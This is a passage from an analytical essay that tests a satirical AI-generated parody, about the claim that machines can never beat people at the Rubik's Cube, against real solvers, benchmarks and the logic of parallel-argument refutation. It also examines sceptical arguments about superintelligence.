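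The researchers trained it on 10 billion positions, at most one in four billion of those that exist. They then tested it on 1,000 cubes, each scrambled with between 1,000 and 10,000 random turns. It solved all of them, 60.3% of them optimally. Another 36.4% of its solutions were two quarter turns too long, and the remaining 3.3% were four too long. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because it is very unlikely that any of the thoroughly scrambled test cubes had appeared in training.

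DeepCubeA's search took about 24 seconds per cube on average, much longer than Kociemba's method or a good human solver takes. The test showed that a neural network can learn to solve positions it has never seen. It did not address every concern in section 10, because the program received each position as data and the test did not involve bad lighting or missing stickers.

The same section claims that an AI may get stuck on a 30-move solution and miss the 20-move one that a person "might intuitively find". In the competition for finding short solutions, people get an hour per cube. As of about June 2024, the best average over three attempts was exactly 20 moves, according to the World Cube Association. No position needs more than 20, so an optimal program's worst result would match that record average.

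### The robot with fingers

According to section 6 of the essay, a robot able to solve the cube one-handed would need mechanical complexity "far beyond current technology". OpenAI had demonstrated such a robot in October 2019, and the essay discusses it in section 8. The robot's hand had five fingers and roughly human proportions. OpenAI trained its controller in simulation, where it gathered the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. The training software kept varying the size of the cube, the friction and other conditions, and widened the range as the controller improved, so that the controller could treat the real world as one more variation.

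This robot supports the sceptic's case much better than the record-breakers do. It succeeded on 20% of the hardest scrambles, which take 26 quarter turns to undo, and 60% of easier ones that take 15. These rates are rough because they came from only ten attempts. Attempts usually failed because the hand dropped the cube, and successful ones took minutes. In the best runs, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned, and a version that relied on cameras alone did worse. The essay's complaint about sensors would have been fair for this robot, so Claude may have mixed up the two.

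The neural network also controlled only the fingers, while Kociemba's method chose the moves. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of deep learning, argued that OpenAI's announcement, "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand", would lead most readers to assume that the network had worked out the solution, when its achievement was in handling the cube. He also pointed to the sensors and the low success rate. OpenAI had disclosed all this, but Marcus was right that the headline invited the misunderstanding.

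The hand did better on robustness, where, according to the essay, robots would fail completely. It kept working, though less well, when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which it had trained on.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the serious form of the hand argument in 1988. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. OpenAI's project fits this pattern. Finding the moves took milliseconds of ordinary computing, while learning to turn the faces took thousands of years of simulated practice. But Moravec expected machines to acquire the harder abilities too, only later, and robots have since improved at everyday handling. In March 2025, Google DeepMind showed robots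 using its Gemini Robotics model to fold origami and pack a snack into a zip-seal bag. The robots had simple grippers rather than humanlike hands, and none of the record-holding cube robots has fingers either.

### Can a general system solve the cube?

The essay's best reason for dismissing the MIT robot is that its builders designed it for a single task. That is true of all the record-holders. DeepCubeA was slightly more general, because its training method also worked on sliding-tile puzzles and some other games, but each needed a newly trained network. The essay's thesis is that no machine will ever beat people at the cube, so one special-purpose machine is enough to refute it. A general system that can also solve cubes would be a different achievement.

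Language models are the obvious candidates, but those of 2025 did badly when they had to work out the moves themselves. In *CubeBench*, a set of tests published in December 2025, leading models had to solve scrambled cubes step by step, and they failed every task that needed a long sequence of moves. Another benchmark from the same month, *Cube Bench* by Dhruv Anand and Ehsan Shareghi, compared seven models that can read images. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the scrambles got deeper, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. They often read the colours correctly and still chose a bad move.

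A model without tools has to keep track of the whole cube as it goes, like a person solving blindfolded. People can do this very well with practice. According to the World Cube Association, the blindfolded record in about June 2024 was 12 seconds, including memorisation. The best models are much stronger now than in December 2025, so these failures do not show a lasting limit.

Tools make the task far easier. Kociemba's method is available as free software, so a model that can run code only has to enter the colours correctly and call the program. *CubeBench* also tested models with an external solver, to separate failures of planning from failures to read or track the cube. Whether a model that uses a solver has solved the cube itself is partly a matter of definition. OpenAI's robot hand divided the work in the same way, with a learned system handling the cube and a conventional program choosing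 the moves.

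## What can a parody of this kind prove about superintelligence?

A parody can refute an argument that superintelligence is impossible if the argument would apply equally well to the Rubik's Cube, but it cannot show that superintelligence is possible or that it would be dangerous. The method suits sections 2 to 10 of the essay, which are mostly about what machines can do, much better than it suits sections 11 to 17. People who object to AI because of its cost, its carbon emissions or their religion usually think it is unwise, but in the essay they conclude that it will never happen.

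### How a parallel argument refutes

The classic example is from the eleventh century. In his *Proslogion*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* dates to 1078, the monk Anselm set out to prove that God exists. In outline:

1. God is the greatest being that anyone can conceive of.
2. If this being existed only in people's minds, they could conceive of a greater one that existed in reality as well.
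3. Nothing can be greater than the greatest conceivable being, so it must exist in reality.

Gaunilo, another monk, replied by applying Anselm's argument to an island. The greatest conceivable island would also be greater if it were real, so by the same steps it must exist. Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo’s reply to Anselm*, presents this as a reductio ad absurdum. If Anselm's proof were sound, there would also be a sound proof that the island exists. There is no such proof, so Anselm's must contain a mistake, although Gaunilo's reply does not identify it.

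A defender of the proof has to find a difference between God and the island that matters to the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* offers one. The qualities that make an island great have no maximum, because another beach or palm tree could always improve it, so the phrase "greatest conceivable island" describes nothing. Knowledge does have a maximum, which is to know everything. This is at least the right kind of difference, because the proof starts from a greatest conceivable being. Others reply that God exists necessarily and no island could, but that doesn't help the version above, which never mentions necessity.

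The cube has the same role in the essay as the island. Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, explains that the strength of such a refutation depends on how closely the two arguments match, how clearly the parallel argument's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. He stresses that the refutation applies to an argument, not to the thesis behind it. Suppose someone says that there are probably no moral principles because rational people disagree about what they are. An opponent can reply that people may also disagree about a mountain's exact height, even though it has one. This reply leaves open whether moral principles exist. The first speaker can also answer that surveyors know how to measure a mountain, but nobody knows how to measure a moral principle.

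Machines beat people at the cube by a wide margin, so the essay's conclusion is clearly false, as a parody of this kind needs it to be. But its premises are often false too, which weakens the parody. Section 8, for example, claims that a record-breaking robot only replayed a solution computed in advance. When a false premise is enough to explain the false conclusion, the parody can't show whether the reasoning was sound.

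Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, argue that parallel arguments are especially useful when two sides have reached a stand-off and each dismisses the other's premises as irrelevant or as assuming what they are meant to prove. A parallel argument moves the dispute to a case on which they agree. The cube is a good case because people who cannot agree on what intelligence is can agree that a robot has solved a cube. They may still disagree about whether the two cases match, but according to Woods and Hudak, a difference breaks the parallel only if it affects whether the conclusion follows.

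### Proving too much

A parallel argument often works by showing that the original's reasoning would also lead to a false conclusion. *Logical Analogies* (Govier, 1985) discusses an example. The writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, since nearly all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them had also started with water, which by the same reasoning would make water a dangerous drug.

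This defeats the argument as Podhoretz put it, but he could have improved it by comparing people who smoke marijuana with people who don't. If the smokers become addicts more often, that is some evidence of a link, and no similar comparison is possible for water because everyone drinks it. The joke about water would no longer apply, though he would still need to rule out other explanations.

The same can happen with AI. "It only follows rules, so it will never outdo us" would also rule out cube solvers and chess programs, which follow rules and do outdo us. A sceptic can repair the argument by naming a task that requires something a rule-following machine cannot have. The parody doesn't refute this new version, but it has been useful because the sceptic now has to say what is missing and give evidence that the task requires it.

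Most arguments about the future of AI are also inductive, meaning that their premises are supposed to make the conclusion likely rather than certain. Pima Open's *Module 5*, from a logic textbook, notes that a parallel argument cannot conclusively refute an inductive argument. It can still weaken the argument, and a closer parallel weakens it more.

### How the cube differs from general intelligence

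The cube is an unusually convenient problem for a machine.

| Feature | Rubik's Cube | Much other intellectual work |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed: one colour on each face | Goals conflict, change and often go unstated |
| Rules | 18 possible moves with known effects | Nobody can list every option or predict its effects |
| Simulation | A computer can try out moves almost for free | Testing a drug or a policy can take years |
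| Checking | A glance is enough | A bad strategy can look good for a long time |
| Measure | Solving time | People disagree about what counts as doing well |

DeepCubeA depended on the first four. It got its practice positions by scrambling a solved cube, but nobody can make practice problems for a hospital manager by starting with a perfectly run hospital and undoing it one step at a time.

So the cube is poor evidence against a sceptic who says that machines will lack practice data for messy tasks, that they cannot learn on the job, or that slow experiments will hold back research. It also doesn't answer someone who says that "superhuman" has no clear meaning where people disagree about what to measure. The cube is among the easiest tasks to check, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones ("The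 missing quadrant in responses to AI", November 2026).

Other arguments do not depend on any of these differences. If a lack of understanding or experience kept machines from performing well, it would also keep them from solving the cube well. The same applies to the claims that Gödel's theorem limits whatever a computer does, or that brains are simply better than chips. Any superhuman machine, including a cube solver, is a counterexample to all of these arguments.

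The differences do not show that the remaining sceptics are right, either. Mathematics shares some of the cube's advantages, since a computer can check a formal proof, and AI has made rapid progress in mathematics. Nobody yet knows how much other work can be made as easy to check.

### Cost

Section 11 of the essay estimates what a superhuman cube solver would require. It assumes 43 trillion training examples, about one for every million positions of the cube, and 1,000 times the computing used to train GPT-3. It puts the hardware at $50 million or more and the staff at perhaps $100 million. The essay gives the price of training GPT-3 as $4.6 million, so the computing would add $4.6 billion. It concludes that these costs "ensure" that people will stay ahead.

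The premises are wrong. DeepCubeA needed less than 1/4,000 of the training examples claimed, and the program that most cube robots use needs no training. Even if the figures were right, the conclusion would not follow, because a high price stops a project only if nobody will pay it. Section 13 itself includes a complaint about the billions that technology companies already put into AI research.

More seriously, the essay changes the argument it parodies. In the starting list in Branwen's prompt, the argument is only that the cost of superhuman solvers outweighs the benefits. Applied to the cube, this gives "It is not worth spending billions of dollars to solve a toy slightly faster", which is true. A reductio needs a false conclusion, so the essay replaces "not worth it" with "never", which is absurd but no longer parallels the original argument.

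Arguments about cost are hard to parody for another reason. Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, finds that Woods and Hudak's account has difficulty with arguments that require weighing reasons against each other. A billion dollars is too much to spend on a toy but would be cheap for a cure for cancer. Two arguments about whether something is worth the money can therefore look alike even though only one is good.

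Some people might argue that superintelligence will never arrive because nobody will be able to afford it. That is a claim about what will happen, so the parody fits it better. But whether the claim is right depends on how fast the costs grow and how much money AI brings in, and we can't infer either from the price of solving a cube.

### Regulation

Section 12 describes a hypothetical "Speedcubing Preservation Act" that keeps AI out of competitions and restricts the development of machines designed to beat people. It adds limits on energy use, arms control treaties, and a licence that requires a solver to demonstrate that it cannot exceed human performance. It also suggests that privacy law could restrict the training data, although scrambled cubes contain no personal information. The section concludes that regulation will keep machines below human level.

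Most people who call for laws against superintelligence want a ban because they think somebody could otherwise build it, which is nearly the opposite of the view the essay mocks. Barring robots from competitions would not make them slower, just as cars are faster than runners even though marathons don't allow them.

A sceptic could still predict that governments will prevent superintelligence. The cube is a bad test of this prediction because a ban on fast solvers would be almost impossible to enforce. One of the robots that beat the human record was made of Lego and a phone. Training the most advanced AI models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily. This difference favours the sceptic, though governments might not agree on a ban or make it work.

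### Climate, religion, culture and the meaning of "solved"

The switch from "should not" to "will not" recurs in much of the rest. The starting list has ten entries on the subjects of sections 11 to 17, and in five of them the only claim is that superhuman AI would be wasteful, harmful or wrong. Juthe discusses an example by the philosopher J. L. Mackie that shows what is wrong with such a switch. A general reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army will be wiped out unless it withdraws. He must not let it be wiped out, and he must not withdraw, because that would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

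Sections 13 and 16 use climate change in a similar way, to argue that the money and energy would do more good elsewhere. That is a reason not to build a cube solver, but it isn't evidence that nobody will. The concern is serious when it is about AI in general. After finishing the main text, Claude told Branwen that many of the ethical considerations, such as environmental impact and the use of resources, "are genuine concerns in AI development". A reader could easily conclude from these sections that the concern is as silly as the inference drawn from it.

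The argument in section 14 is that God is the ultimate problem-solver and made people in his image, which gives them a divine mandate to solve cubes. The essay calls this perhaps its "most profound and unassailable" argument and suggests that building a rival solver could be sacrilege. But building one can be sacrilege only if it is possible. And religious claims about human dignity rarely depend on people being the fastest at anything.

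According to Section 15, a robot cannot share in the friendships and stories of competitive cubing. That may well be true, but it doesn't affect how fast a robot can solve a cube. People still hold competitions and break one another's records, years after robots became faster than them.

Section 17 argues that "solved" is a social convention because people could have preferred a pattern to solid colours. They could have, but this would not have helped them compete with machines, since a robot can reach any legal pattern in at most 20 moves. Getting from one position to another always takes the same number of moves as solving some scramble. The essay's targets here are people who call intelligence a social construct. They often have a good point about who designs the tests and whom the tests favour, but that point does not commit them to any view about how well machines will do.

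### Whom the essay parodies

Branwen asked the model for "fallacious arguments" that people use to play down the risks of AI. Because he asked for bad arguments, we can learn little from the ones it produced about how good the best sceptical arguments are.

The names in the starting list make the choice of targets look worse. The list calls Hinton a sceptic, but he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including the possibility that it will become more intelligent than people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks really has argued that fears of malevolent AI are misplaced, but the list credits him with the view that robots are too imprecise to solve a cube quickly. The published essay mostly omits these names, although its mock peer review opens with praise from a "Dr. Jeffrey Cubedon", who is presumably Hinton.

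The satire sometimes also targets people who worry about AI, although the prompt asked for a satire of people who don't. For example, the essay's ethical guidelines require researchers to obtain consent from cubes, guard against "unintended solving" and prepare for a "Cube Singularity".

The parody leaves out several sceptics who make better arguments. In his 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised for a particular way of life, whether an octopus's or a person's. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replied convincingly that the human speciality is much broader, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. Chollet also argued that science already improves its own tools, yet advances only steadily because the problems keep getting harder. The parody can't test that argument, because a Rubik's Cube solver does not have to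 design its successor.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in October 2016, which he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. A cheetah might once have seemed as fast as anything could be, he says, but then people built motorcycles. He disputes that a machine would rapidly improve itself and take over:

- Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, so great intelligence does not guarantee control over less intelligent creatures.
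- A surgeon cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it to become better. An AI's abilities may be just as entangled.
- Brilliant people stranded on an island could not make microchips, because much of what we call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation.
- A mind has to learn from the world and from other people, and neither can be sped up much.

None of these arguments turns into a plainly false claim about cubes, but they could still be wrong. Ordinary people get cats into carriers every day, and programmers can copy a program, alter the copy and test it, which no surgeon can do with a brain. The argument about learning from the world is better, and it depends on the lack of a simulation that takes little compute.

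Cegłowski also uses parody. He describes a joke-telling robot that rewrites its own code over a weekend until it is so funny that humanity dies laughing. The story shows only that a runaway AI sounds ridiculous when its goal is comedy. It lacks the essay's main strength, which is that everyone knows machines can solve cubes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are even further from the views in the essay. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and a faster cube robot would not be evidence against any of these claims.

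In the essay's defence, a satire may attack bad arguments if people really use them, and people do use these. Searle's 2014 review and Myhrvold's remarks about hard problems come close to the essay's versions, and both men had large audiences. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the 2017 paper "pretty accurate" about the arguments its writer has seen against AI or its dangers. This is one person's impression, and the writer believes that advanced AI would almost surely kill everyone. But the writer also thinks most of the arguments for that conclusion are bad, so the judgment is not simply loyalty to one side.

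### From possible to dangerous

Branwen asked in the prompt for a satire of arguments that AI poses no danger, but the essay is mostly a parody of arguments that machines cannot surpass people. These are different claims, since cube solvers already surpass people without threatening anyone.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* tries to close the gap by defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens even against active opposition. Under this definition, anything more intelligent than all of humanity would be in control, and the writer says no further steps are needed. That assumes the conclusion. If a machine greatly exceeded people in almost every intellectual task, it would not follow by definition that it would get its way. Someone who thinks such a machine would be dangerous has to argue that it would pursue goals of its own or serve someone else's harmful ones, that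 it could act on them, and that people would be unable to stop it.

The cube provides no evidence for or against any of these steps. A robot that can only turn the faces of a cube is harmless because it can do so little, so its harmlessness is no reason to think that a machine that can do almost everything would also be harmless.
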